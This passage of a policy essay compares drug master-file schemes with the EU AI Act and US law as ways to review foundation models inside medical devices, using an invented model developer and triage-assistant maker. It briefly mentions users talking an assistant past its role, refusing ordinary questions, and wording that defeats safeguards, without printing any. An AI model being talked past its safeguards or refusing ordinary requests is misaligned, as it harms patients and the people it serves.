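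Another reason to begin with volunteers is that the FDA is still working out what it needs to know. According to the minutes of the meeting about Contrast Llama, agency staff said they didn't really know what they expected of language models and would learn as they went along. The 2026 list is much more specific, but the FDA is still asking for comments on what a file should contain. Reviewers would learn from a few voluntary files which items affected their decisions and which only took time to read. If the FDA or Congress later made filing compulsory, it could base the requirements on that experience.

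### What a general AI regulator could copy

Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device centre, said in the agency's announcement of the discussion paper that the paper's approach could serve as "a potential model for regulators around the world". Tarver was talking about medical devices. Whether master files would work for AI in general depends on how much of the system a regulator without the FDA's power over products could reproduce.

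A general regulator could copy the paperwork fairly easily. Developers could submit confidential files on their models, and deployers in hiring, lending or education could cite those files with a letter of authorization. The FDA's list of contents would need only modest changes, such as replacing medical benchmarks with tests relevant to lending. The regulator could also require developers to notify it and their customers of changes. It would need staff who could evaluate the files, and a law that protected trade secrets from public-records requests.

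The incentives are much harder to copy, because they come from the FDA's power to keep a finished product off the market. Fernhill asks Oxbow for a letter because it needs authorization to sell its assistant. Oxbow has a commercial reason to agree, since Fernhill might otherwise choose a different model. If the evidence in the file is poor, the FDA can refuse or delay authorization, and both companies lose money. If Fernhill didn't need authorization, it would have much less reason to ask for the letter.

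The application also normally prompts the FDA to read the file. A regulator that received no applications would need another reason to open a file and another way to decide which files to read first.

An application also supplies the context of use, meaning the specific question, product and conditions that the evidence is meant to cover. *Safe before sale* (2024), an Ada Lovelace Institute discussion paper on applying the FDA's methods to foundation models, argues that regulators must consider the model and its data, and also where people will use an AI system, how competent those people are and whether they can choose not to interact with it. Oxbow can't put most of this in its file because it doesn't know what every customer will build, so Fernhill provides it in its application.

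Some uses of AI in the FDA's own field already fall outside this arrangement. Covington gives the example of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs for side effects after they go on sale. A drug company generally keeps the documentation for its monitoring procedures and shows it to the FDA during an inspection, so there may be no application in which to cite a master file. Covington asks whether a file could still help the agency's inspectors. It probably could, since an inspector could consult the file on a vendor's model with the vendor's permission. But the company would already be using the model by then, and inspectors can't visit every company at once.

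Consumer products are an even larger exception. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. If Oxbow offered a general-purpose chatbot, a patient could ask it about chest pain and get much the same advice that Fernhill's assistant gives, even though Oxbow hadn't applied to the FDA or filed anything. Some health products also avoid premarket review. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users personalized wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no premarket submission. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". A company that has designed its product to avoid FDA review has little use for a master file, because the FDA would read the file during that review.

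A general AI regulator would therefore need to tie the files to some other decision that deployers cared about. In sectors that already require approval, the approving body could consult a developer's file much as the FDA would. A public purchaser, such as a school system, could refuse to buy a tutoring product unless the regulator had reviewed the relevant part of the model developer's file, although a company that lost that contract could still sell to everyone else. A regulator that could order products off the market, but not approve them beforehand, would also give deployers some reason to want a file available, but it might not read the file until after the product had hurt someone.

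## The case for compulsory filing and advance assessment

Some people think voluntary filing is too weak for an AI model that thousands of products depend on. They would require developers to file, and the regulator to assess each file before anyone relies on it.

If filing is voluntary, a developer with reassuring test results has more reason to file than one with alarming results. If Oxbow knew that its model handled overdoses badly, it might not file. The FDA couldn't infer much from that, because a developer might also not file if it has few medical customers.

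Review could also come too late. Suppose Oxbow's model runs inside 3,000 products, of which 30 need FDA authorization. If the FDA followed its practice for drugs, reviewers would not judge the file until the first of those 30 applications arrived. By then, people might already be using many of the other 2,970 products.

A shared component also concentrates risk. If each of the 3,000 products had its own model, and each model had a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault, about 30 products would be faulty, probably in different ways. If all 3,000 share one model with the same 1% chance, the average is still 30, but the actual number will be either zero or 3,000. One careful reading of the shared model's file might catch a fault that affects all of them, if the file contains some sign of it.

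These arguments support two separate rules, one requiring developers to file and one requiring the regulator to assess filings in advance. No existing system that resembles a master file clearly has both. European drug regulators assess some suppliers' evidence in advance, but only when the supplier requests it. The EU's AI law requires developers to document their models, but nobody certifies the documents for customers to use.

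### Certificates for active substances

In Europe, API by Scotty, the crystal maker in the FDA's invented example, could also apply for a certificate of suitability before it had any customers. The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM), a Council of Europe body, issues the certificates. According to EDQM's *Certification*, the scheme began in 1994 with the chemical purity of drug substances and added factory inspections in 1999. EDQM describes the certificate as the preferred, but not mandatory, way to show that a substance meets European standards.

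Those standards are the monographs of the European Pharmacopoeia, each of which lists the tests a substance must pass and the limits it must meet. The certificate is meant to show only that the monograph's tests, plus any extra ones printed on the certificate, can suitably control the quality of this supplier's substance. An extra test might be necessary if Scotty used an unusual solvent that left traces the monograph's tests weren't designed to detect.

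Scotty sends EDQM a dossier, and assessors decide whether it supports that claim. The scheme's rules require the assessors to be independent and impartial (EDQM, 2021). All the countries that have signed the pharmacopoeia's convention recognize the resulting certificate, as do some others, including Canada and Australia. EDQM also shares its assessment reports with national regulators, so they can check the reasoning behind a certificate.

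Drugs Are Us would then put a copy of the latest certificate in its application, with Scotty's signed permission to use it. The certificate replaces much, but not all, of the evidence about the crystals. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the EU, and its *QWP Questions and answers (Q&A)* (2026) lists what the applicant must still do. Drugs Are Us must test batches itself, name every factory involved, and supply data on any property that matters to its product but that the certificate doesn't cover, such as particle size.

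Drugs Are Us must also check whether the certificate suits its product. When EDQM sets limits for impurities that the monograph doesn't mention, it considers how patients take the medicines already approved with that substance, and the highest daily dose. If Drugs Are Us plans a higher dose, a longer treatment, or an injection of a substance that patients usually swallow, it has to decide whether those limits are still safe. An AI certificate would raise the same issue. If a regulator had assessed Oxbow's model for letter-writing and record-keeping, Fernhill couldn't assume that the findings also applied to using it with patients who have chest pain.

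A new certificate lasts five years. In *Submit changes*, EDQM asks holders to apply for renewal about six months before the certificate expires. EDQM renews each certificate only once, and the renewed certificate has no fixed expiry date. A holder that forgets to apply loses the certificate permanently and has to start again.

EDQM can also act sooner. Its *Suspension or Withdrawal of a Certificate of Suitability, Closure of an Application* (2024) allows it to suspend a certificate if an inspection finds that a factory breaks manufacturing rules or doesn't match the dossier, or if the holder fails to keep the dossier up to date. A suspension normally lasts no more than two years. EDQM can permanently withdraw a certificate for falsified data or a refusal to be inspected. A committee generally decides within two weeks, and the holder then has 14 days to ask it to reconsider, but can't introduce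 new information.

Scotty must tell its customers immediately, and EDQM posts the decision and the reason for it in a public database. Regulators receive further details in confidence. Drugs Are Us can therefore check the status of Scotty's certificate at any time and doesn't have to rely on Scotty to report a problem.

Most of this system would transfer to AI without much trouble, except for the monograph. EDQM certifies a substance's chemical purity against its monograph in the pharmacopoeia, and there is no agreed equivalent for foundation models. Before it could issue a similar certificate to Oxbow, a regulator would need a published set of tests with pass marks. Otherwise, it would have to certify something narrower, such as the accuracy of Oxbow's account of its training data.

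### Plasma and platform certificates

Some medicines contain proteins from donated human blood plasma. Their safety depends partly on who the donors were, what infections were common where they lived, and how the collection centres tested the donors. A customer can't learn most of that history from a vial of plasma, just as Fernhill can't learn the history of a model's training data by chatting with the model.

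A plasma master file contains this information, from collection up to the point where the manufacturer pools many donations. EMA's *Plasma master file (PMF) certification* describes two steps. EMA first evaluates the file much as it would an application for a medicine. If satisfied, it certifies that the file complies with European legislation, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. Each company that sells a medicine made with the plasma then updates its licence to include the certified file.

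*Regulators' Perspective* (Reinhardt, 2020) notes that certification is optional here too. But a company that opts in has to update the file and have it recertified every year, with new data on infections among donors and on inspections. One certified file can serve several medicines and medical devices, and one medicine can cite several files. The yearly cycle is probably a better precedent for AI than EDQM's five-year one, because the donor population keeps changing even if the paperwork stays the same.

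The plasma scheme is a weaker precedent for secrecy. EMA's *Plasma master file certificates* publishes the names of the holders, which include CSL Behring, Grifols and Takeda. These companies make plasma medicines themselves, so the holder is often its own customer. In those cases the certificate mainly saves EMA from rereading the same evidence for each product.

The EU is about to add a certificate for platform technologies, which more closely resemble foundation models. A platform technology is, roughly, a method that a company reuses to make several different medicines. The compromise text of a new medicines law, the Council of the European Union's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026), provides for certified master files on such platforms. The file's owner would have to pass relevant information without undue delay to the companies whose medicines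 depend on the file. EMA or a national authority could request an inspection, and if the owner refused, EMA could suspend or end the certification.

The European Parliament gave the wider reform final approval in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). Many of its provisions have a 24-month transition, according to Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026), so it may take some years to learn how well the platform files work.

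### What the EU already requires of AI developers

The AI Act comes closer to compulsory filing than the drug schemes do. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model, the Act's term for a foundation model, to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must include the model's architecture, its intended tasks, how the developer trained and tested it, and where the data came from. The required contents overlap heavily with the FDA's suggested list. Some open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

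But Oxbow wouldn't have to send this documentation anywhere until someone asked. The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), the transparency chapter of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, commits developers to provide it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and it may ask on behalf of a national authority. (Developers also owe deployers some information directly, though less of it.)

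The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing the duty on 2 August 2026 by demanding information, getting access to models or ordering recalls.

BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that developers who have signed the code must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, without waiting for a request, before they put one of the most capable models on the market. The report covers how the developer identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. A developer that hasn't signed can show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

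This is advance filing without advance assessment of the kind used for European drugs, because the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the developer releases the model and issues no certificate afterwards. The report also covers different dangers from the ones that worry Fernhill. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) singles out four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A model could do well on all four and still give dangerous medical advice, such as telling someone with a heart attack to lie down for a while.

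Article 78 of the Act protects the information developers hand over. Authorities must respect trade secrets, keep the information secure, ask only for what is strictly necessary, and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion is sensible for an investigation, but a master file is useful only if the regulator keeps it for the next application.

### No way for a deployer to cite the AI Office

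The Act gives the people checking a product one way to get evidence about the model it is built on. Suppose Fernhill sells its assistant in France, and the French authority investigates after several bad recommendations. The Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses, so the assistant would probably count as high-risk. If the authority has done all it reasonably can to get information about Oxbow's model and still can't finish its investigation, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. Under Article 75(3) of the Act as adopted in 2024, the AI Office must then supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days, and the French authority must keep that information confidential.

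As with a master file, the product's reviewers would see Oxbow's evidence and Fernhill wouldn't. But the process starts only once an authority suspects that something is wrong. Fernhill can't start it and has no right to see the results.

The route also doesn't help the people who check a medical device before it goes on sale. In Europe, a notified body usually does this. It is a private organization that a government has designated to assess products. The Act gives notified bodies no equivalent right to ask the AI Office about a model. The reviewer who most needs Oxbow's evidence, and could still use it to prevent harm, would have to get it from Fernhill, which doesn't have it.

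Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed some of this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It gave companies more time to meet the requirements for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Until those requirements apply, an authority has less to investigate under Article 75(3). The regulation also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for products whose maker, or a company in the same group, developed the underlying model (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force, strengthening AI Office*, 2026). That responsibility took effect on 2 August 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, mentions exceptions that remain with national authorities.

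So if Oxbow built a recruitment tool on its own model, a single office could look at both the tool and the model. Fernhill and Oxbow are separate companies, and the new arrangement doesn't cover them. Drug regulators invented the master file for companies in this position.

The EU would need at least three additions to make the existing duties useful to Fernhill. Oxbow would have to deposit its documentation with the AI Office before anyone asked for it. The office would have to record a finding about some part of it. And Oxbow would need a way to authorize a notified body or national authority to rely on that finding for a named product. The first addition is a small step from Article 53, but the second is much larger because it commits the AI Office to a judgement that others will act on.

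### Confidential filings in the United States

American state laws also require developers to submit confidential information. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, the largest developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. Developers can also black out trade secrets in the safety documents they publish, but must keep the full versions for five years.

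These filings, like the EU model report, are about disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A triage assistant that harmed one patient at a time would fall outside the definition even if it harmed more people in total over several years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies mainly on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Neither law has a procedure for a deployer to cite what the state holds.

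In December 2026 the news site Transformer described three federal proposals, none of them yet law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. This would give advance assessment legal force. But the government could allow a model's release without settling what the FDA would ask about Fernhill's assistant. Unless the evaluators could also pass their evidence to the FDA, Fernhill would learn only that the government had not blocked Oxbow's release.

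### Cost, delay and false reassurance

Compulsory filing would cost some developers more than it saved them. In the earlier invented example, these would be developers with fewer than 11 medical customers. Legislators could exempt small companies, as California and New York do by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That is fair to start-ups, but revenue is a poor measure of danger because a small company's model can end up in many products. A duty that began when a certain number of deployers in regulated fields used the model would fit the argument about shared faults better, though someone would have to count those deployers.

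If the duty to file applied only to models with medical customers, it might also drive developers out of medicine. Applying it to every widely used model would remove that incentive to leave, since Oxbow would have to file whether or not it served Fernhill. Oxbow could still leave the country's market to avoid a single filing, but it would lose all its customers there.

Delay is a harder problem. EDQM's *Management of applications for new Certificates of Suitability* (2021) allows assessors 115 working days for a first assessment, or about five and a half months. If they need significant further information, the applicant has up to 180 calendar days to reply, and the assessors then have another 92 working days. A second round can add up to 90 calendar days and 92 working days. An application that used all of this time would take almost two years. Developers often replace their models faster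 than that, so the regulator might certify a model that Oxbow was about to retire.

Supporters reply that the assessment need not delay the model's release. Oxbow could sell the model while the regulator read the file, and only deployers who wanted to cite the finding would have to wait. Without advance assessment, those deployers would wait anyway, since reviewers would start reading Oxbow's file only when the first application arrived. A regulator could also use work that others had already done. According to RAPS's *Euro roundup EMA finalizes guideline on chemistry of active substances*, EDQM has a faster route for substances whose files certain other regulators, including those of the UK, Australia and Canada, have already accepted.

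Not every update would need the full process either. EDQM allows its assessors 23 working days for a minor change and 46 for a major one, and holders can make some small changes before reporting them. This works because chemists broadly agree on which changes to a manufacturing process are minor. Nobody has a comparably reliable way to sort changes to a foundation model. A little extra training might leave a model's medical advice unchanged or make it noticeably worse, and Oxbow might not know which until it had tested the new version. If every update counted as major, each would take nine weeks to assess, and the certificate could always apply to an outdated version of the model.

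The third objection is that people will take a certificate to mean more than it does. The FDA avoids this by never approving drug master files. EDQM does issue a certificate of suitability, but warns that it doesn't show that a factory follows good manufacturing practice, because the assessors don't evaluate that when they read the dossier. EMA issued guidance for applicants because regulators found, after long experience with certificates, that some of the applicants' responsibilities needed to be spelled out. That suggests, though it doesn't prove, that some drug companies had been relying too much on the certificate. Those companies had specialist regulatory staff, and a school or small employer buying an AI product would probably be more easily misled by a certificate.

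A regulator can reduce the risk by keeping the applicant responsible, as EMA does. It can also certify narrower claims. "This model is safe for health care" is easy to misuse, whereas "Oxbow's training data did not contain these four medical tests" is hard to misread and would answer a question that Fernhill can't. Fernhill would need several such findings, however, and would still have to connect each one to the safety of its own product.

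## The case for showing the evidence to deployers

Fernhill can't read the file, whether Oxbow files it by choice or under a legal duty. Some people think Fernhill should be able to read whatever the triage assistant's safety depends on, because Fernhill is accountable for the assistant.

The practical reason to show Fernhill the evidence is that Fernhill, unlike the regulator, can change the product. Suppose Oxbow's file records the model's problem with long conversations. An FDA reviewer who reads this can ask questions or refuse the application. Fernhill could have the assistant repeat back a patient's medicines before giving any advice, or pass the patient to a nurse after 15 messages, but it would have little reason to do either if it didn't know about the problem.

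European drug regulators let the customer read part of the supplier's file, and only the regulators read the rest.

### The two parts of a European drug file

Instead of a certificate, a company that supplies an active ingredient in Europe can submit an active substance master file. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Active Substance Master File Procedure* (2018), the holder divides the file into an open part (the Applicant's Part) and a closed part (the Restricted Part). If Scotty sold its crystals to Drugs Are Us in Europe, it would send both parts to the regulator but only the open part to Drugs Are Us, which would copy that part into its own application. The open part is still confidential, and nobody may pass it on without Scotty's written consent.

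| Subject | Open part | Closed part |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Every company and site involved, a flow chart and a short description | Detailed steps, such as temperatures and reaction conditions, and the evidence that the process works |
| Raw materials | Nothing | How the supplier controls them |
| Impurities | Those that the applicant may need to control | Those tied to the details of the process, if the supplier shows that nobody needs to control them in the finished substance |
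| Testing | The specification, the test methods, evidence that the methods work, and results from actual batches | Any reasons for the specification that would reveal the process |
| Storage | Stability data | Nothing |

The open part must contain enough for the applicant to take "full responsibility" for judging whether the specification can control the substance's quality in a particular medicine. If the wrong reaction temperature produces a harmful by-product, Drugs Are Us can learn from the open part that the by-product might appear, how to test for it and how much is acceptable. It doesn't need to know the temperature at which Scotty runs the reaction.

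The rule is stricter where testing works less well. A company can't show that a whole batch is sterile by testing a few vials. So if the product won't be sterilized again, regulators may ask the supplier to put its full sterilization evidence in the open part.

Scotty initially decides what is confidential, and it has an incentive to make the closed part large. But regulators read both parts and can tell Scotty to move information into the open part.

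Like the FDA, European regulators make an exception for biological substances, and the guideline doesn't allow a closed part for them. Testing can't fully establish the quality of these substances without extensive knowledge of how the manufacturer made them, so an applicant without that information couldn't take responsibility for the medicine. The same principle applies to plasma master files, which the holder must make available to the applicant if they are different companies.

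### What the AI Act gives deployers

The EU's AI Act also requires different information for regulators and customers. Under Article 53, a provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as Oxbow, must document the model for regulators and inform companies that intend to build on it. Oxbow must give Fernhill enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to comply with the Act. Oxbow can still protect its trade secrets, and the same open-source exemption applies.

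Fernhill also has to comply with medical device law, and the Act is less clear about whether Oxbow must help with that. Recital 101, in the Act's preamble, refers to downstream companies' obligations under "this or other regulations", but Article 53 itself mentions only those under the Act. Fernhill would probably have to rely on the more general requirement that it understand the model's limitations.

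The European Commission publishes the minimum contents as *Annex XII*. They would mainly help Fernhill's engineers connect their product to the model, and include the model's intended tasks, its licence, the software it works with, and the format and maximum size of its inputs. Oxbow must also describe the type and origin of its training data and how it curated the data. The list doesn't include test results or known failures.

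The *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, specifies whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. Developers give downstream companies the items meant for them without waiting for a request.

Fernhill would learn that the training data included, say, text crawled from the web and text from users, and would get a general description of how Oxbow cleaned the data. Only the authorities could ask how Oxbow selected the data, whether the data covered health care, and how Oxbow looked for bias or unsuitable sources. Fernhill would see the model's size as a range, such as 100 to 500 billion parameters, while the AI Office could get a more exact figure. The recommended length for the architecture description is 20 words.

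The form has no line for evaluation results or failure modes, even in the authorities' columns, although Article 53 requires developers to document their evaluation results for regulators. This omission is the largest difference from the drug file, whose open part includes the test methods and batch results. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) compares the Act's documentation with a model card, but a developer could supply everything in Annex XII without the test results and known failures that a model card describes.

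Fernhill could ask Oxbow for more information. In the code's *Transparency Chapter*, developers commit to answering requests from downstream companies within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, if the information is necessary to understand the model's capabilities and limitations as they affect the customer's product. Fernhill could therefore ask how well the model handled chest pain in conversations of more than 20 messages. But it would first have to suspect that long conversations were a problem, and Oxbow could still refuse on grounds of trade secrecy. Fernhill could then complain to the AI Office under Article 89 of the Act. A drug regulator, by contrast, reads both parts during its review and can correct the split before it approves the medicine.

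The 14-day commitment also covers only developers who have signed the transparency chapter. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

### How much companies disclose in public

Public documents are easier to study than private exchanges between developers and their customers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering one kind of information a developer could disclose. Its team had contacted 23 companies. Seven of the 13 scored companies wrote reports on their own practices, and the team gathered public information about the other six, partly using an AI agent.

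Scores varied widely around the average of about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduced those risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

Fernhill would struggle to answer its questions from these disclosures. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model, so Fernhill couldn't rule out contamination. Most companies published results for capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for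 information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than the rest, which may mean that business customers can get more information by insisting on it. But four companies are too few to establish that, and a public index can't measure what developers tell customers in private.

People who buy or use AI medical devices have a similar problem at a later stage. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) collected 1,105 public summaries of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2021 and 2025. They searched the summaries for keywords, then read the relevant passages to see whether each one offered real evidence on six aspects of trustworthiness. They found no relevant evidence in 586 summaries and analysed the remaining 519.

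Of those 519 summaries, 57.6% had evidence of robustness, such as how the device handled noisy or missing data. Only 25% had evidence of fairness, such as separate results for different groups of patients, and 8.3% had evidence of traceability, such as records of where the data and model came from. No summary covered all six aspects, and 128 (24.7%) covered none. The last figure probably understates the gap, because it omits the 586 summaries that the researchers had already set aside. With those included, about 65% of all the summaries covered none. The researchers found no significant improvement over the five years.

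They also cite an earlier review of 692 FDA-cleared devices, in which only 3.6% of the validation datasets came with information on patients' race or ethnicity. 81.6% of the reports gave no information on age.

When a public summary omits a test, the manufacturer may still have run it and given the FDA the results in the confidential application. But a hospital comparing two triage assistants would often have only the summaries and whatever the manufacturers chose to tell it.

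### The argument for letting outsiders look

Some people would go further and let independent researchers see the evidence too. Spina Alì and Yu (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, criticized the draft AI Act for giving access only to public authorities. They pointed out that outsiders had discovered racial bias in software for detecting pedestrians, managing health care and predicting reoffending.

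These cases show that outsiders can find serious faults, but not that they need a developer's confidential file to do so. In the health care and crime cases, researchers compared the software's scores with people's actual records. This supports letting outsiders test Fernhill's assistant more than it supports letting them read about Oxbow's training methods.

The evidence from drugs is more relevant. Spina Alì and Yu note that independent reviews have shown some approved drugs to be unsafe or ineffective, and that these drugs were then withdrawn or relabeled. Regulators had approved them after reading the companies' evidence.

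Spina Alì and Yu propose a system for AI like the one that the European Medicines Agency uses for clinical trial data. Anyone who registers with the agency can read the trial reports on screen, and people who prove their identity can download them. Drug companies can ask the agency to black out commercially confidential passages, but trial results don't automatically count as confidential. For AI, Spina Alì and Yu suggest that reviewers could work with random samples of the training data instead of the full set. They also suggest delaying publication, perhaps by a year, to protect developers. A foundation model can be replaced within a year, however, so researchers might find a fault in a version that Oxbow no longer sold.

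### Why developers want secrecy

Developers mainly worry about competition. Oxbow may have spent a lot of money learning which data to use and how to train on them, and a rival that could read the results would save much of it. Spina Alì and Yu explain that copyright and patents protect the core parts of an AI system poorly, so companies depend on secrecy. Companies can use trade secret law against someone who steals the information or breaks a contract, but not against a rival that makes the same discovery independently.

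The other worry is that disclosure would help people misuse the system. Spina Alì and Yu give the example of an artist who pulled a cart of 99 smartphones around Berlin and made Google Maps show a traffic jam. The artist needed only a basic understanding of how the service worked. If Oxbow shared its account of how people get past its safeguards, each company with a copy would be another place someone could steal it from.

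Secrecy hurts developers too. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that it makes developers' safety claims hard to verify, and that good documentation can reduce a careful developer's legal liability. They cite research on nuclear power, based on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough records of how a company manages risk can have this benefit. A list of known faults is riskier to share than those records, which show the company being careful. If Oxbow told Fernhill about a fault that later injured a patient, the patient's lawyer could use the list to show that both companies had known about it.

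### What an open part could contain for AI

The drug rule gives the applicant what it needs to take responsibility and lets the supplier keep the rest. Applied to Oxbow's model, it might produce a division like this:

| Subject | Open part for Fernhill | Closed part for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether they overlap with named medical tests, and how old the medical guidelines in them are | Sources, proportions and filtering methods |
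| Evaluations | Health results, including bad ones, and tests that Fernhill can repeat | Questions that Oxbow keeps secret so that nobody can train a model on them |
| Known failures | The kinds of conversation in which the model fails, and how often | The exact wording that defeats the safeguards |
| Updates | Dates and expected changes in behaviour | How Oxbow trained the new version |

This would ease much of the worry about competition, since very little in the open column would help a rival build a similar model. The rival's sales staff could still use the health results if they were bad. Under EU law, information can qualify as a trade secret if it is commercially valuable because it is secret, so Oxbow might argue that even an embarrassing test result qualified. A regulator would need the power to move such results into the open part, as drug regulators can.

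The division would be less reliable against misuse, because a skilled attacker can sometimes work out the details from a general description. Oxbow may also have many more customers than a drug supplier, including people who have only just signed up online. It could reduce the risk by giving the open part only to deployers that are preparing a regulated product and have signed a confidentiality agreement.

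The ban on closed parts for biological substances is the strongest precedent against this compromise. If regulators applied the same ban to foundation models, Fernhill would need to read the whole file, and Oxbow would probably refuse to supply it.

But the whole file might help Fernhill less than a vaccine maker's records help an applicant. Even Oxbow can't reliably predict from its training records how a new version will answer patients, so it has to test each one. Fernhill would probably gain more from being able to repeat Oxbow's health tests on each new version than from a full account of the training. It would still have to trust some of Oxbow's findings, such as whether the training data had contained the test questions.

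## The case for judging only the finished product

If Fernhill tests its triage assistant thoroughly enough, it may not need Oxbow's records. Patients use Oxbow's model only as part of an assistant that also includes Fernhill's instructions, protocol library and filters, any of which can make the advice better or worse. Some people conclude that safety is a property of the finished product and that a file about one component adds little.

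The FDA's plan to evaluate the final device rests on a similar principle. WSGR thinks test results for a foundation model alone are unlikely to show that a device built on it is competent. Even if Oxbow's model passed a medical exam, the assistant could send a stroke patient home because Fernhill's library contained an outdated protocol. The model might also have a weakness that never affects patients because Fernhill has designed around it.

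### How the FDA might test a device

The FDA's idea of a "competency-based approach" comes from how medicine assesses doctors. No exam can cover every patient a doctor will meet, so examiners test a range of skills, and senior doctors then supervise the new doctor at work. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares the FDA's two phases of testing to board exams and supervised practice.

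In the first phase, benchmarking, the device maker runs many tests that don't involve patients' care. Innolitics lists the ten elements the FDA has proposed. The examples on the right apply them to Fernhill.

| Element | A failure it might expose in the triage assistant |
|---|---|
| Recognizing danger | Reassuring a patient whose symptoms are slowly getting worse |
| Staying within its role | Letting a user talk it into prescribing, or refusing ordinary questions |
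| Admitting uncertainty | Sounding sure about advice that experts dispute |
| Clinical knowledge | Overlooking a dangerous drug interaction |
| Gathering information | Settling on indigestion without asking whether the pain has spread |
| Calculation | Confusing pounds with kilograms when checking a child's dose |
| Communication | Using words that a frightened patient can't follow |
| Robustness | Changing its advice when the patient lists the same symptoms in a different order |
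| Performance across groups | Giving worse advice to people who write in a dialect |
| Acting on its own | Cancelling an appointment without asking a person to confirm |

The last element is for devices that carry out tasks, so Fernhill could skip it if the assistant only gave advice. Fernhill would set its methods, scoring rules and pass marks in advance. Any scorer, including an AI model, would have to be independent of both Fernhill and Oxbow.

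The source of the pass marks is less clear. Lenz argues that they should follow from a device's design requirements, and that the FDA hasn't discussed how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Covington adds that the agency hasn't said how much evidence it would expect at each level of risk.

The second phase is clinical confirmation. The FDA suggests five approaches, in rising order of rigor and of patients' exposure to the device:

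1. Fernhill runs the assistant on information from past patients.
2. Fernhill runs a shadow deployment on live cases, hiding the advice from staff.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge how the assistant handled real cases, in some designs without knowing which advice came from it.
5. Fernhill recruits patients and follows what happens to them, perhaps assigning some at random to use the assistant and others to receive ordinary care.

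Not every device would need the fifth. The result would also depend on what the device is compared with. Innolitics reports that the FDA has suggested a panel of clinicians or a median clinician. According to WSGR, the agency also asks whether the right comparison is sometimes the care a patient would get without the device, which may be none. An assistant that caught 90% of emergencies might look poor compared with a panel of emergency doctors but very useful compared with a patient deciding alone.

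### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after

Even good testing before release will leave some doubt. The FDA has asked whether it could accept more doubt if the maker promised closer monitoring afterwards. Fernhill might do a smaller clinical study, then repeat its benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the model changed. Independent clinicians would review a sample of real conversations, and Fernhill would watch for signs of worsening performance.

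Innolitics has lobbied for this trade since 2024. It argues that a study done months before launch measures one version of the model on one group of patients, and that a company has to pay for it before earning any revenue. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, and it continues as long as people use the product. Innolitics builds test systems and prepares FDA submissions for AI companies, so it would probably gain clients if the route to market became cheaper.

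The FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale. MedTech Dive describes a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Lenz is more doubtful about the agency's willingness to rely on data gathered after release. Earlier FDA guidance allowed such data to settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option.

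Monitoring can also be slow to find a rare fault. Suppose the assistant has 1,000 conversations a day, and in one of every 10,000 it tells someone with an emergency to stay home. Clinicians who review a random 1% of conversations will read ten a day and find a dangerous one about every 1,000 days. By then, roughly 100 patients will have received the bad advice. A complaint might alert Fernhill sooner, and Oxbow's list of known failures would help reviewers focus on the riskiest conversations.

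### The industry's case for existing rules

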